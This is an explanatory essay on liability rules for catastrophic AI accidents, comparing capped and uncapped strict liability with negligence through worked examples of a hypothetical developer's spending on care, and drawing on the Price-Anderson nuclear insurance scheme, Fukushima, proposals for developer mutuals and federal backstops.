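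A strictly liable firm pays for its care and for the harm it causes, but its payment for harm cannot exceed L, the smallest of the harm H, the cap and the firm's assets. The firm minimises x + p(x)L, so it stops spending on care where −p′(x)L = 1. If L equals H, the firm faces the same problem as society and chooses the best level of care, without a court or regulator having to work it out. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) credits the first proof of this result to a 1973 article by Brown. If L is less than H, the firm spends too little on care.

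As a hypothetical example, suppose a frontier developer is about to release a model that could cause a $100 billion accident. If the developer takes no care, the chance of the accident is 1%, and each million dollars spent on care removes about 2% of the remaining risk. If the developer spends x million dollars, the chance of the accident is p(x) = 1% × e^(−0.02x).

Each additional million dollars spent on care reduces the developer's expected damages, p(x)L, by about 2%. This saves more than a million dollars only while expected damages are above $50 million. The developer therefore spends until p(x)L falls to $50 million, at x = 50 × ln(L/5), with L in billions of dollars.

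If there is no cap and the developer has enough assets to pay in full, its expected damages start at $1 billion. It spends about $150 million to cut the risk to 0.05%, which brings expected damages down to $50 million. With a $10 billion cap, expected damages start at $100 million, so the developer spends only about $35 million, which cuts the risk to 0.5%. With a cap of $5 billion or less, expected damages start at no more than $50 million, and the developer spends nothing.

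| Most the developer can lose | Spending on care | Risk of an accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (the full harm) | $150 million | 0.05% | $50 million | $200 million |
| $50 billion | $115 million | 0.1% | $100 million | $215 million |
| $20 billion | $69 million | 0.25% | $250 million | $319 million |
| $10 billion | $35 million | 0.5% | $500 million | $535 million |
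| $5 billion or less | Nothing | 1% | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The last column shows the total cost to society. A cap at half the harm adds only $15 million to it, because the care the developer gives up was barely worth its cost. A cap at a tenth of the harm adds $335 million. The exact proportions depend on the formula, but *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) proves the general pattern that a firm with assets below a certain level takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

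The example also assumes that every accident does the same harm. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, let the harm vary, and a cap then reduces care more than comparing it with the average harm would suggest. Suppose nine accidents in ten do $10 billion of harm and the tenth does $910 billion, so the average is still $100 billion. Under a $50 billion cap, the developer pays $10 billion nine times in ten and $50 billion the tenth time, an average of $14 billion, so it spends $51 million on care instead of $115 million. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest suggest charging firms the average harm after every accident. This would bring care back to $115 million, but the developer would owe the full $50 billion allowed by the cap for an accident that did $10 billion of harm. Some advocates of uncapped liability would use punitive damages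 in a similar way, to make firms pay in advance for risks too large to insure.

### Why negligence resists a cap better

Now suppose the developer is liable only for negligence, and courts set the standard of care at the best level, $150 million. The developer can spend that much and owe nothing, or spend less and risk paying damages up to the cap. If it spends less, its cheapest option is to spend what it would have spent under strict liability with the same cap.

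With a $50 billion cap, carelessness means spending $115 million on care and expecting to pay $50 million in damages, or $165 million in all. Meeting the standard costs $150 million, so the developer meets it. With a $20 billion cap, carelessness costs only $69 million plus $50 million, so the developer ignores the standard. In general it complies if

50 × ln(20) ≤ 50 × ln(L/5) + 50,

which simplifies to L ≥ H/e, or about $37 billion. Any cap above $37 billion therefore leaves care at its best level, whereas under strict liability every cap below $100 billion reduces care. If the cap falls just below $37 billion, spending drops at once from $150 million to $100 million, and the risk almost triples. From there down, negligence and strict liability produce the same care.

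A cap weakens the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability, because meeting the negligence standard removes all liability, while care under strict liability only makes liability less likely. Summers (1983) first analysed this difference in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, using a model where firms are indifferent to risk and liability insurance is unavailable. Shavell extended the analysis to risk-averse firms that can insure. However, a developer that meets the standard still has a 0.05% chance of causing the accident, and its victims would then receive nothing under negligence. Under strict liability with a $50 billion cap, they would recover half their losses.

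This advantage also depends on how courts treat causation. In the calculation above, a careless developer pays for every accident it has, but in many cases a defendant can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that this defence removes the advantage in a case like this one. Under the $50 billion cap, the careless developer has a 0.1% risk of an accident and a careful one would have a 0.05% risk, so half of the careless developer's accidents would have happened anyway. If courts can tell which half, its expected damages fall from $50 million to $25 million. Carelessness then costs $140 million in all, $10 million less than meeting the standard.

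In *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009) favour a different approach, in which the firm pays the harm multiplied by the probability that its negligence caused it. After every accident, the careless developer would then owe half of $100 billion, or $50 billion, which the cap would not reduce. Its expected damages would return to $50 million, and it would meet the standard. Courts would have to estimate how much each lapse raised the risk, which would be difficult for an AI system whose failures even its maker doesn't fully understand.

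### What courts must know

A court has less to establish under strict liability, because it needs to measure only the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out the best level of care and how much care the firm took, as Shavell points out in his 2005 survey.

Courts' mistakes about the standard of care can matter more than the cap. If courts set the standard too low, at $60 million, the developer will spend only that much, leaving a risk of about 0.3%. Raising the cap above about $6 billion, or removing it, would not change this. Strict liability with a $20 billion cap would lead to slightly more care. If courts set the standard too high, at $180 million, a developer with no cap would still comply, because falling short would cost it at least $200 million in care and expected liability. With a $50 billion cap, falling short would cost as little as $165 million, so the developer would ignore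 the standard and spend $115 million on care.

Courts also can't enforce care they can't see. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, it might be how seriously engineers follow up a strange test result. Negligence gives a firm no reason to spend money on such precautions, since they don't help it meet the standard. Strict liability does, because they reduce the chance of an accident even if no one sees them.

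### The activity level

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) showed that negligence also lets firms do too much of a dangerous activity, even if they do it carefully and courts make no mistakes. In Shavell's example, careful taxi drivers still hit some pedestrians but owe them nothing under negligence. Competition then keeps fares too low to cover the pedestrians' losses, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares would include those losses.

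Suppose each model release carries the risk in the example. If the developer takes the best level of care, a release costs society $150 million for care and $50 million in remaining expected harm, or $200 million in total. The release is worthwhile only if its benefits, after all other costs, exceed that total. Under negligence the developer pays only the $150 million, so it will go ahead with a release worth $170 million, which leaves society $30 million worse off. Under strict liability without a cap, it would pay the whole $200 million and hold the model back.

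A cap undermines this advantage of strict liability. With a $10 billion cap, a release costs the developer $85 million and society $535 million, a shortfall of $450 million. The shortfall is only $50 million under negligence without a cap, and it is the same under strict liability with a $50 billion cap. In this example, strict liability discourages releases more than negligence does only if the cap is more than half the harm.

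Courts could in principle treat releasing too many models as negligent, but they would have to decide how many are worthwhile, which is harder than judging whether a particular precaution was reasonable. Shavell mentions that courts could instead make the activity more expensive by setting the standard of care above the level that would otherwise be best, or the government could tax the activity. In the example, a tax of $50 million on each release would make up the shortfall under negligence.

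### Care that limits the damage

The discussion so far has assumed that care makes an accident less likely. Some precautions instead reduce the harm an accident causes without changing its likelihood. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that, with these precautions, a strictly liable firm takes either full care or none.

Suppose that the chance of an accident is 1% whatever the developer does, but each million dollars spent on care removes about 2% of the remaining harm. The best level of care is still $150 million, which now reduces the harm from $100 billion to $5 billion. The developer would then expect to pay $50 million in damages, for a total cost of $200 million. If it instead spends nothing on care, it pays the full cap when there is an accident. With a $10 billion cap, its expected cost is then $100 million, so it chooses to spend nothing. With any cap above $20 billion, spending nothing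 has an expected cost of more than $200 million, so the developer spends the $150 million. Partial care never lowers the developer's total cost under a low cap. With a $10 billion cap, for example, cutting the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion doesn't reduce the damages it would owe.

A $10 billion cap is therefore worse here than in the original example, where the developer still spent $35 million. A $25 billion cap is better here, because the developer spends the full $150 million instead of $80 million. Under negligence, the developer takes full care with any cap above $15 billion.

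Many firms can both make accidents less likely and limit the harm when they happen. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest describe a shipowner who can buy navigation equipment to prevent a wreck and lifeboats to save people after one. A cap in the middle range leads the owner to buy no lifeboats and more navigation equipment than is worthwhile, because any wreck without lifeboats will cost the owner the whole cap. An AI developer in the same position might test a model exhaustively before release but neglect ways to shut it down quickly afterwards.

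### Victims who can protect themselves

Victims can sometimes reduce the harm too. A hospital can install backup power, and a company can keep its software up to date. If strict liability compensates them in full, they have no financial reason to do either. A cap gives them a reason, because they bear any losses above it.

This favours caps, but the law can achieve the same thing without them. If victims who take too little care lose some or all of their damages, victims have a reason to protect themselves and the firm still faces liability for the full harm. This defence is less effective at limiting how often victims expose themselves to risk. In Shavell's example, careful pedestrians walk too much if drivers must pay for every accident, and careful drivers drive too much if pedestrians bear the loss. He proved that no liability rule based on care can correct both, because each side would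 have to bear the whole loss. A fine could correct both if the firm paid the government for the harm and victims bore their own losses.

### Firms that dislike risk

The developer in the example is indifferent to risk, so it treats a 0.5% chance of losing $10 billion like a certain loss of $50 million. A risk-averse firm would pay more than $50 million to avoid that chance, and would usually take more care under the same cap.

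Risk aversion is also an argument for limiting liability. Shavell's 2005 survey shows that if a risk-averse firm can't buy insurance, the best level of liability is somewhat below the full harm. A small reduction in liability spares the firm some risk and reduces safety very little. In the example, a $90 billion cap would raise the total cost to society by only about $300,000. But this argument supports only a cap close to the full harm, and it doesn't apply if the firm can insure. It is also weak for large companies whose shareholders invest in many firms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* assumes in its analysis that firms are typically indifferent to risk.

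A firm that can't pay in full has little reason to insure voluntarily. If the developer has $10 billion in assets and no insurance, care and expected losses cost it $85 million. Suppose an insurer can check how careful the developer is and offers to cover the whole $100 billion for a premium equal to the expected claims. The developer would then spend $150 million on care and $50 million on the premium, which is $115 million more than before, largely to protect other people. Shavell found in 1986 that a firm indifferent to risk always refuses such a policy, and a risk-averse one refuses if its assets are low enough. Compulsory insurance prevents the firm from refusing, but it restores full care only if insurers can monitor the firm.

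Limited assets differ from a legal cap in that money spent on care is no longer there to lose in an accident. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that this can lead to more care under strict liability than under negligence. The effect is negligible when accidents are rare. For the developer with $10 billion, it adds less than $100,000 to spending on care.

### Losing customers after an accident

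A firm that causes a disaster may lose business as well as pay damages. If the developer had a $10 billion cap and also expected to lose $10 billion in future profits, it would act as though L were $20 billion and spend $69 million on care, twice what it would spend with the cap alone. With no cap, the same expected loss would raise spending only from $150 million to $155 million. The prospect of losing business therefore increases care most when the cap is low, so how much harm airlines' caps did depends partly on whether airlines lose passengers after crashes.

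The threat of losing customers adds to the deterrent effect of damages only if the developer would survive paying them. If damages would bankrupt the developer, its owners would lose the future profits whether or not customers left.

Customers must also be able to tell careful firms from careless ones. In Shavell's 1980 article, diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but not which restaurants are to blame. A restaurant that cleans up its kitchen can't charge more for its meals, so without liability none takes enough care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that an AI disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would hurt the whole industry's reputation. Each developer would then bear only part of the commercial damage from its own accident.

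### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every victim sues and wins at no cost. Shavell's 2005 survey cites several estimates that put the administrative cost of the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Shavell concludes that an injurer should ideally pay for the harm plus everyone's legal costs. Some injurers are also never traced. If the developer had an even chance of escaping liability, full liability would give it the same incentive as a $50 billion cap, and a $10 billion cap would give it no incentive. A firm that expects a government bailout will discount its losses in the same way.

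It also assumes that the firm knows the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds overconfidence common in young industries with many start-ups. If the developer believed the risk was a tenth of its true size, it would spend only $35 million under unlimited liability, the same as it would under a $10 billion cap if it knew the true risk.

The model also leaves out competition. Friedman argues that developers are in a race, and that money and computing power spent on safety let rivals get ahead. Care then costs a developer more than it costs society, because the sales it loses go to other developers. If every dollar spent on care also cost the developer a dollar in lost profit, it would spend $115 million on care under full liability, the same as it would under a $50 billion cap without that loss.

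These effects compound. Suppose the developer has a $50 billion cap, believes the risk is half its true level and loses another dollar of profit for every dollar it spends on care. It will act as though it could lose only $12.5 billion, and spend $46 million on care. Removing the cap would raise its spending to $80 million, still little more than half the $150 million that would be best.

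## The case for capped strict liability with compulsory insurance

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, so Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed in 2024 that the law require it to. The scheme in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* is modeled on American nuclear law. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for the worst AI accidents, and nobody else would be liable for them. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance for it. Trout has since joined an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, as Trout (2026) discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*.

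The scheme would cover only "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, would stay under ordinary law. A statute could define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

### One liable firm and a cap

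The argument for making developers strictly liable is that they can prevent a catastrophe more cheaply than anyone else. They know far more about their models than their customers do, and customers can do less to prevent harm as models act more independently. Strict liability also makes the law more predictable, which matters to an insurer that must set a premium before any court has ruled on what reasonable care means.

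Exclusive liability concentrates the incentive to take care on the firm that can best act on it. In the example from the previous section, a developer that alone was liable for a $100 billion accident would spend $150 million on care. If a court would instead divide the damages equally among the developer, a cloud provider and three companies that used the model, the developer would expect to pay only $20 billion and would spend $69 million on care.

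Making only the developer liable also lets it buy more insurance. Suppose insurers are willing to lose $10 billion on any one AI accident. If victims could sue all five firms, each firm would want a policy, and insurers would have to assume that one accident could trigger all five policies, so they could sell each firm only $2 billion of cover. If victims could sue only the developer, it could buy the whole $10 billion.

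Under this scheme, the other four firms lose their liability to victims and, with it, their reason to be careful. A hospital that gave a model control of its equipment without any testing would owe its patients nothing. But exclusivity normally governs only whom victims can sue. As Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the liable firm can usually still recover money from others, for example under a contract. A developer could therefore require the hospital to test its systems and to reimburse the developer for accidents caused by a failure to test. This works less well against users who have no money or who never signed a contract.

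The cap is mainly meant to make the insurance affordable. Insurers know so little about AI catastrophes that unlimited cover would be prohibitively expensive, if anyone offered it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* also argues that AI could bring large benefits to people who never pay for them, which would justify keeping premiums down. A cap need not encourage carelessness if it is set well above the firm's assets and the firm is insured up to it, because more money would then be at stake than under unlimited liability without insurance.

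### What compulsory insurance adds

If a developer has to insure the whole harm and the insurer can see how careful the developer is, the premium gives the developer an incentive to be careful that its own limited assets don't provide. The premium could also correct over-optimism. Developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, and those that worry least will tend to move fastest, so the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risk. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value.

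In the previous section, a developer that believed the risk was a tenth of its true size spent only $35 million on care, even under unlimited liability. With compulsory insurance, the developer's spending depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. If the insurer prices the risk correctly, each of the first 150 million dollars spent on care reduces the premium by at least a dollar, so the developer will spend $150 million however safe it thinks its model is. Insurers also tend to charge extra for risks they find hard to estimate, whereas developers tend to underestimate the risk. The argument assumes that insurers judge the risk better than developers do, which is hard to verify when the accident has never happened.

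Compulsory insurance also prevents adverse selection. When insurance is voluntary, the riskiest firms are the keenest to buy it, which pushes up premiums and drives safer firms away.

Finally, the paper argues that insurers would act somewhat like regulators. Insurers in most markets have little reason to pay for safety research, because their competitors benefit from it too. They may also hesitate to impose strict safety rules in case customers leave. The paper argues that neither problem should arise for AI catastrophes, because insurers would have to pool their money to offer any cover, and developers would have no other insurer to switch to. The pool would then gain from studying the risks, inspecting its customers and lobbying for stricter regulation. Regulators could control the premiums of such a monopoly, or developers could set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

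### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because electricity companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million. The government promised another $500 million and capped liability at the total, $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (2005), an analysis reposted on a nuclear news blog, calls the $500 million figure arbitrary and says one reason given for it was that a claim of that size would not upset the federal budget.

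In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a charge on other reactor owners of up to $5 million per reactor, payable after an accident. By 1982 there were 80 large reactors, so the charges could raise up to $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this matched the old cap, and the government's share ended.

The act still has this structure, with much larger amounts. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) to show how two hypothetical accidents at a single reactor would be paid for.

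| Source of money | Maximum | $5 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Equal charges on all 95 reactors | $15.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Whatever Congress decides | None set | Nothing needed | $33.7 billion unfunded |

The site's operator buys the private insurance every year. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If damages exceed $500 million, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes an equal share of the rest, up to $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise that limit to $165.9 million. After the $5 billion accident, each reactor's owner would owe about $47 million.

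Owners pay these charges only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. Collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years, so victims might have to wait. Subsidy critics at Earth Track add that money paid so slowly is worth less than its face value. At 5% interest, $15 billion collected on this schedule would be worth about $13 billion at the time of the accident.

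The insurance and the charges total about $16.3 billion, which is the cap on the industry's liability. Congress has committed to consider further relief above that amount, but the act doesn't guarantee payment or specify a source of funds.

Under the US Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Congress has extended the act five times, most recently in 2024, when it added forty years and moved the expiry date to the end of 2065.

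The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers were ready to pay families' living expenses by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, although the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. This shows that insurance arranged in advance can pay quickly, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle a catastrophe, because no American nuclear accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance or required a charge on other reactor owners.

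### How large the subsidy is

Without the cap, an operator would need to buy more insurance or carry more risk, so the cap is worth money to the operator even if no accident happens. Estimates of its value vary enormously.

In 1975 the General Accounting Office put the value of the liability cap at between $317,000 and $403,000 per reactor per year in 2001 dollars, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, got a much higher figure. They fitted a curve for how likely losses of each size were, using the premiums that operators paid for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They then used the curve to estimate the cost of insuring losses above the cap. They put the subsidy at $60 million per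 reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Grist reported that the government's Energy Information Administration estimated it at roughly $30 million.

In a comment on *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) then found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The corrected figure for the higher cap is about $2.3 million. That would hardly affect a plant's finances, since a large reactor could earn about $744 million a year at 2006 prices, according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights.

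But Anthony Heyes, writing for the Cato Institute (2002), did not trust his own correction and said the true number might well be ten times higher. The method assumes that insurers know the real odds of a disaster and set their premiums accordingly, but he thought no one knew those odds. An estimate for AI would face the same difficulty, with even less experience to draw on.

The size of the subsidy matters less if the government would pay anyway. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry collapse, so taxpayers already carry the risk without being paid for it. An explicit scheme at least lets the government charge a fee and impose conditions. Trout and colleagues report that the Price-Anderson Act has brought the government a modest net income, but this doesn't show that the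 fees were high enough, because the catastrophe they were meant to cover hasn't happened.

### Whether the nuclear scheme made plants safer

The charge after an accident is the same for every reactor, including the one that failed. After the $50 billion accident in the table, an operator with a single reactor would owe $165.9 million, or about 0.3% of the harm. It would also lose its reactor and its reputation, which might cost it billions of dollars, but Heyes notes that even these losses would be far below the $100 billion that a worst-case accident could cost. The government's old indemnity fees also gave operators little incentive to run their plants more carefully, because the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output.

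Any safety benefit therefore has to come mostly from the insurers and from the operators' interest in one another's safety. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells nuclear liability insurance in the United States, regularly sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares its reports and recommendations with customers. The operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* recounts a case in which the institute told a utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that managers had ignored its warnings, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

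This is good evidence that companies can police each other, but weaker evidence that shared liability makes them do so. Operators could be charged for each other's accidents from 1975, but they founded the institute only in 1979, after Three Mile Island had damaged the whole industry's reputation and brought the threat of tougher regulation. The $5 million charge was probably too small to matter. The institute's warning about the two executives was also powerful partly because it went to a regulator that could shut the plant.

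The effects of liability are hard to isolate because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects every reactor, which might prevent an operator from cutting corners even if it had a financial reason to. Heyes found almost no hard evidence on how the cap had affected safety. In a 1990s Canadian court case about a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter testified that an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro showed it had discretion over safety, even under regulation, and looked for cheaper alternatives to safety spending. He concluded that the cap raised the risk of an accident, but said nobody could tell by how much.

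### Unlimited nuclear liability and Fukushima

Most countries with nuclear plants make the operator strictly and exclusively liable and cap what it owes. Japan chose unlimited liability in 1961, and Switzerland and Germany removed their caps in the 1980s. None of the three required unlimited insurance, which no one sells. German operators had to show that they could pay €2.5 billion, and they met most of this requirement by guaranteeing one another's debts.

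Japan built more than fifty reactors without a cap on liability, which counts against the American industry's view that nobody will build reactors without one. But Japanese law also provided for government help if an operator couldn't pay, so investors may never have expected to bear the full cost of a disaster.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was liable without limit, but Japanese law required it to have only ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion) of financial cover for the site. Damages to the public have since exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The government set up a body to fund compensation and keep TEPCO solvent, charged other nuclear operators to help pay for it, and took majority control of the company in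 2012.

The American scheme had about $12 billion arranged in advance at the time, roughly eight times as much as Japan required. That money would have been available to victims of an American accident, while victims in Japan depended on a rescue that the government had to improvise. This is the best evidence for compulsory insurance, but it is weaker evidence for a cap, because Japan could have required more insurance and kept liability unlimited.

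An American accident on the same scale would also exceed the cap. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for an accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion, about half the damages from Fukushima. Any further compensation would depend on Congress.

Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, well above the existing defences, but the company commissioned more research instead of raising them. TEPCO's managers may not have believed the estimate, in which case no liability rule would have helped much. They may also have assumed that the company would never have to pay for the worst outcome alone, and they would have been right, since it was rescued.

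### Making AI developers pay for one another

Friedman would make AI developers collectively liable for damages that the responsible firm can't pay. Suppose there are five frontier developers, and one causes a $100 billion accident but can pay only $20 billion. The other four would owe the remaining $80 billion, divided according to how risky each firm is. A firm with a 40% share would owe $32 billion. A formula would estimate each firm's riskiness from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

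This differs from the Price-Anderson Act in two ways that should strengthen the incentive. A safer firm owes less, whereas reactor owners all pay the same. Each firm also has far more at stake in its competitors' behaviour, because there are only a few frontier developers to share the cost. Friedman expects developers to audit one another, agree on safety practices and share tools that make models safer. At present a developer that invents such a tool has little reason to give it to a competitor, but under shared liability it would benefit if the tool prevented the competitor's accident.

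However, the proposed formula is a crude measure of care. A developer that doubled its safety team would owe the same amount if its computing power and revenue stayed the same, much as a nuclear operator could not reduce its indemnity fee by being more careful.

Firms might also take more risks if they expected competitors to pay. Friedman's main answer is that competitors would owe nothing until the responsible firm had exhausted its own ability to pay. Victims already bear the losses above that point, so the scheme would only shift those losses to firms that are better able to prevent the accident. He would allow exceptions where a bankruptcy might itself be dangerous, for example if it let a less scrupulous company buy the firm's technology. In those cases, competitors' payments could be loans.

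A more serious difficulty is that one accident could bankrupt several developers. In the example, a firm that owed $24 billion and had only $15 billion would fail because of someone else's mistake, and the remaining firms would owe even more. The Price-Anderson Act avoids this by limiting each reactor's charge and spreading the payments over years. A similar limit for AI would protect careful firms but leave victims with less.

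Nuclear operators also found it easier to cooperate, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories. AI developers compete directly and have secrets to protect. Friedman points out that many large American law firms jointly own mutual insurers, although they compete for clients. He would also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law to remove any doubt that they are legal.

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual for AI developers, which they suggest could enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared research. They expect it to provide most of the cover for catastrophes, because conventional insurers won't. Investors could supply some of the rest by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens.

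### Federal backstops

Above some level of harm, only a government can pay. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that developers and their insurers cover the first losses from a catastrophe, an industry pool the next layer, and the federal government anything beyond that. This would go further than the Price-Anderson Act, which leaves losses above the industry's share to a later vote in Congress. CSIS proposes no amounts itself, but reports that Trout and colleagues sketch a version with roughly $500 million in the first layer and a pool in the low tens of billions. It considers the exact figures less important than ensuring that federal money is used only after the industry's runs out.

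CSIS prefers the nuclear model to the federal terrorism insurance programme, which it describes as closer to a subsidy. CSIS wants the industry to keep a large stake in preventing accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly warns that a badly designed backstop could encourage severe recklessness.

The proposal is staged because nobody yet has the data to set the amounts. CSIS would first create a national database of AI incidents and find out which losses insurers are excluding from their policies. Congress would also need to define in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. A vague definition could delay payments. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses.

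In a second 2024 paper, Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk of catastrophes too large to insure, including human extinction. Developers would pay before any harm occurs, which avoids the problem that nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks respondents for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will say. Answers that are more common than respondents predicted earn a bonus. In theory, this makes honesty each respondent's best strategy as long as enough of the others are honest. Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. But honest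 experts can still be wrong, and if they all made the same mistake, the fee would be wrong too.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many supporters, and so rewards research that is useful to the whole industry. The formula sets a project's total funding by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing.

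### Where to set the cap, and how to keep it there

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* suggests that raising a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their activity but not to take more care, because extra spending on precautions achieves little against very rare disasters. That holds only if useful precautions run out. In the previous section's example they never do, since each extra million dollars removes about 2% of the remaining risk. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, the developer would spend $184 million under a $200 billion cap and $265 million under full liability, so the risk would be five times as high under the cap as under full liability.

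A $200 billion cap may also be too low for the richest developers. The paper calls for a cap well above what the liable firm could pay, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, had more than $300 billion in shareholders' equity at the end of 2024, so the cap would reduce what victims could collect from it.

But a $200 billion cap is far too high to insure. Trout and colleagues think cover for companies using AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030, if insurers cooperate. The Price-Anderson Act deals with this conflict by setting the cap at the most the industry can insure, including its own pool, regardless of how much harm an accident could cause. A $16 billion cap for AI would be easier to insure, but the developer in the example would then spend only $58 million to prevent a $100 billion accident, leaving a risk of about 0.3%, six times the best level.

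Better estimates of the possible harm would show legislators how much of it a proposed cap would leave uncovered. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, recommends that the federal government have insurers price hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorist attacks.

Inflation can also shrink a nuclear cap, as it shrank the airlines'. The $560 million limit of 1957 did not change until 1982, and by then it had lost more than two-thirds of its value. Canada kept a cap of C$75 million from 1976 until 2017. The American charge per reactor now rises with inflation every five years. This has worked, since the total cap in 2002, about $9.5 billion, was worth almost the same after inflation as today's. The total still falls when reactors close.

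Adjusting the cap for inflation may not be enough for AI, because the harm a model can do may grow much faster than prices. Legislators could instead require a new estimate of that harm every few years and reset the cap to match.

They could also give the cap an expiry date, as Trout recommends, but the nuclear precedent suggests that legislators may keep extending it. Congress meant the original nuclear act to last ten years while the industry established itself, and Legal Planet (2016) notes that it was never supposed to be a permanent subsidy. The latest extension takes it to 108 years.

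### Whether AI accidents resemble reactor accidents

*Catastrophic Liability* defends the nuclear comparison by limiting it to civilian power, where the damage could also exceed what any company could pay. It concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

A deeper difference, according to CSIS, is that a nuclear accident is a single event at one reactor, while a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries, with no regulator in common. The United States has about a hundred reactors, all in known places and under one regulator. CSIS concludes that a nuclear-style scheme for AI would need new ways to decide what counts as an accident and to divide the first losses among developers and the companies that use their models.

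Trout's proposal partly avoids this problem by covering only catastrophes. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would happen at an identifiable place and time, and the developer would be the only defendant. A model that gave slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people would be much harder to fit into the scheme, even if it did more harm in total.

After an accident, a regulator can shut down a reactor, and the reactor's insurer can demand repairs before renewing the policy. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, other people can keep using their copies. The insurer can raise the premium for the developer's next model, but it can't make the developer withdraw the published one.

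## The case for strict liability without a cap

When a legislature caps liability, someone other than the developer bears the losses above the cap. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that AI developers should expect to pay for all the harm they risk, even harm too large for any company to pay for. He proposed this in 2024 in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. (Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract.) In October 2026, he was still calling for changes to American law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

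His main concern is harm to third parties, who have no contract with the developer. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would give developers and their customers wide freedom to divide liability between themselves by contract.

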